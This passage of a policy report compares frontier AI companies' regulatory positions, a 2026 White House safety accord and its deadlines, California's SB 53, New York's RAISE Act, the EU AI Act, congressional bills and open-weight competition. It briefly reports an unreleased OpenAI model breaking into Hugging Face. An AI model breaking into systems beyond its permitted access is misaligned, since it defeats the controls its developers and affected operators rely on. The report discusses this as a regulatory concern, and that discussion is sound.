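| OpenAI | Industry-wide limits on how far AI exceeds human ability | Keeps a rival from pulling far ahead |
| Google DeepMind | A standards body that tests models | Gives established companies influence over the tests |
| Meta | Competition and liability, with no common pace | Protects its plans for open AI from early restrictions |
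| Nvidia | No general slowdown | Sells more chips as AI development grows |
| xAI | A slower pace, but no body led by rivals | Gives it time to catch up without rivals writing its rules |

Nearly every company favors rules that would suit its business, so a company's position on regulation is poor evidence of how dangerous its leaders think AI is. These commercial motives don't prove that anyone is insincere. A profitable rule can still prevent harm, and Amodei worked on AI risk before Anthropic existed.

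### What six companies signed at the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026, is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four points:

- Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry. They also make sure that models don't break into other systems.
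- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from these teams and auditors and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the document "morally binding". It creates no legal duties but allows for the measures to become law later.

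Companies could sign the agreement even if they disagreed about the danger. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, as though nothing more was needed. According to Duball, Zuckerberg also called it a start, though he and Amodei had disagreed two weeks earlier about whether the industry needed a common pace.

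The four points don't limit the speed of development or define a dangerous level of ability. They also set no safety standard for release and no penalty for breaking the promise. The companies had disagreed about most of these subjects, but even Zuckerberg accepted independent evaluation, which the agreement includes. Leaving out the disputed subjects probably made it easier to get all six signatures. But Trump opposes federal AI legislation and wanted the companies to police themselves, so he might have rejected stricter terms even if every company had asked for them.

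Without a common pass mark, two signatories with the required controls, auditor and board committee could still respond differently to the same alarming audit findings.

### From four points to five deadlines

The original agreement had no dates. In early December, after a meeting with the government's AI task force, the companies accepted the deadlines listed by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Stan names SpaceX as the signatory instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The table's last column lists what the companies can still decide for themselves.

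| Deadline | Commitment | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and authority |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who it is and when the audit ends |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Which controls to add, and how soon |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict they are |
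| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the meeting takes place on time |

Outsiders will be able to check fairly easily whether a company has hired an auditor or published a roadmap, but they will find it much harder to judge whether the safety team can stop a release. The "minimum" standards are internal, so there could be six different minimums.

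Meeting the deadlines would require more change at some companies than at others. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators. The Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so forming one by the end of December would be a substantial change there. The agreement could therefore raise the lowest standard of safety practice among its signatories, even if it adds little at the most careful ones.

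Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants standard measurements, a duty to fix the problems they find and a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed tests. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the agreement a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

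### State laws that enforce a company's own plan

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

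SB 53 lets each developer decide how much risk is too much. One developer can promise to hold back any model that could help a novice make a pathogen, another can promise only to add filters, and both comply if they follow their own frameworks. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

California's law still makes it harder for a developer to ignore a promise. When xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 without the usual report on its tests, it broke only its own commitment. A large developer that did the same in California today could be violating the law. The law helps most when a company has promised something specific, which also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

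The law deliberately lets companies design their own safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies have much of the technical expertise, and that a rule adopted too early could lock in a poor method. Because waiting is also dangerous, the law requires companies to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later, and it lets government bodies check companies' claims. The report recommends that California build up its capacity for such checks and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The approach it defends suits the industry fairly well, and one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI. That is no reason to dismiss its argument, but companies have an interest in keeping the first stage of regulation from leading to a stricter second one.

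According to Ziosi, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was originally stricter. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. New York will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them, but they will still write their own frameworks.

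### What the European Commission can enforce

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test those models, describe and reduce the risk, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based.

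A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in 2025. Meta refused, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. Mistral's signature matters because the code requires a safety framework, and Mistral had not kept its promise in Seoul to publish one.

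Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and order developers to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, far more than a $1 million fine in California.

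Under the code, each developer still writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, rather than meeting a single numerical limit set by the EU. But officials can conclude that a company's measures don't meet the Act's requirements, even if the company considers the danger slight.

Much of the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so an important part of the danger may arise before these rules apply. Amodei's proposal and the first point of the Joint Commitment both cover training, but neither is law.

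### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed none of its main frontier AI bills by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the three leading proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table shows whether each proposal and existing rule sets a required level of safety or only makes a company follow its own plan.

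| Rule | Status | Who decides what is safe enough? | Main power of the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | Signed, voluntary | The company | None |
| SB 53 | In force | The company, in its own framework | Fines |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The company, in its own framework | Fines |
| EU AI Act | In force | The company first, with review by the Commission | Fines and removal from the market |
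| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Mostly the company, since the bill sets no binding federal standards | Blocking dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | The regulator, before each advanced model's release | Refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The company, within any limits the government sets | Blocking models and limiting growth in ability |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a common level of safety because the same regulator would judge every company's model, though much would depend on the standard the regulator chose. The SAFE AI Act could lead to binding limits, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time if Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could cause enormous damage within a year.

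OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require embedded evaluators, according to Rubio-Licht. The bill's power to block a model goes beyond anything in SB 53. But without a federal standard, the government would have to show that a particular model was dangerous, and a developer that disagreed could contest every case.

### Open-weight developers outside the agreement

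No Chinese developer signed the Joint Commitment, and neither did Mistral, Microsoft or Amazon. Developers of open-weight models are especially important to include, because users can download a model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody monitors its use.

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. The strongest open-weight models now come from China and are still some months behind the best released models. They are even further behind the more capable models that the leading American companies have not released.

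Safeguards against misuse of closed models achieve less when open-weight models catch up quickly. Suppose a closed model becomes able to guide a serious cyberattack in January, and an open-weight model reaches the same level in July. If every closed developer has good safeguards, they delay attackers by about six months. After that, attackers can download what they need, so the open-weight developer's practices determine the minimum protection against that kind of attack. The closed companies' safeguards still stop people who lack the skill or hardware to run their own model, but a determined group can get around them.

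In those six months, software companies could still use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar, which was the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Preparing for a new biological weapon would probably take longer, because people have to develop, test and manufacture vaccines.

For dangers that only the most capable systems pose, overall safety does not yet depend on the least careful open-weight developer. If only three or four companies have AI that can build its own successors, a rule that binds those companies covers every source of that danger for now. The Joint Commitment, or a stricter agreement with the same members, could therefore do more to prevent a loss of control at the frontier than to prevent misuse of older abilities.

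That advantage shrinks if the leaders slow down alone. Suppose they are six months ahead and halve their pace while everyone else continues as before. After a year, the leaders have made six months' worth of progress and the others twelve, so the two are level. The leaders have reached this point six months later than they would have at full speed. If they had stopped completely, the others would have caught up after six months, so the delay would also be six months. However much the leaders slow down, they can gain only as much time as their original lead before the others catch up.

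Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is more than a lead of some months would allow. The leaders might be able to slow down for longer than their lead suggests, because developers who learn from their models would then have less to copy. Amodei also wants to slow Chinese developers directly. InfoQ reports that he would combine domestic regulation with strict export controls on chips, limits on remote access to data centers, and action against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

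Chinese developers may see such controls as an attempt to keep them behind, which would make a safety agreement harder to reach. Musk's plan for mutual testing would include them as equals, but it would require Chinese and American companies to show rivals their unreleased models. So far the two governments have taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline could help contain an accident, but it does not require any developer to take more precautions.

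The EU's AI Act applies to some of these developers because it covers Chinese models offered in the EU. The European Commission could fine a developer or stop it from offering a model there, but it could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.
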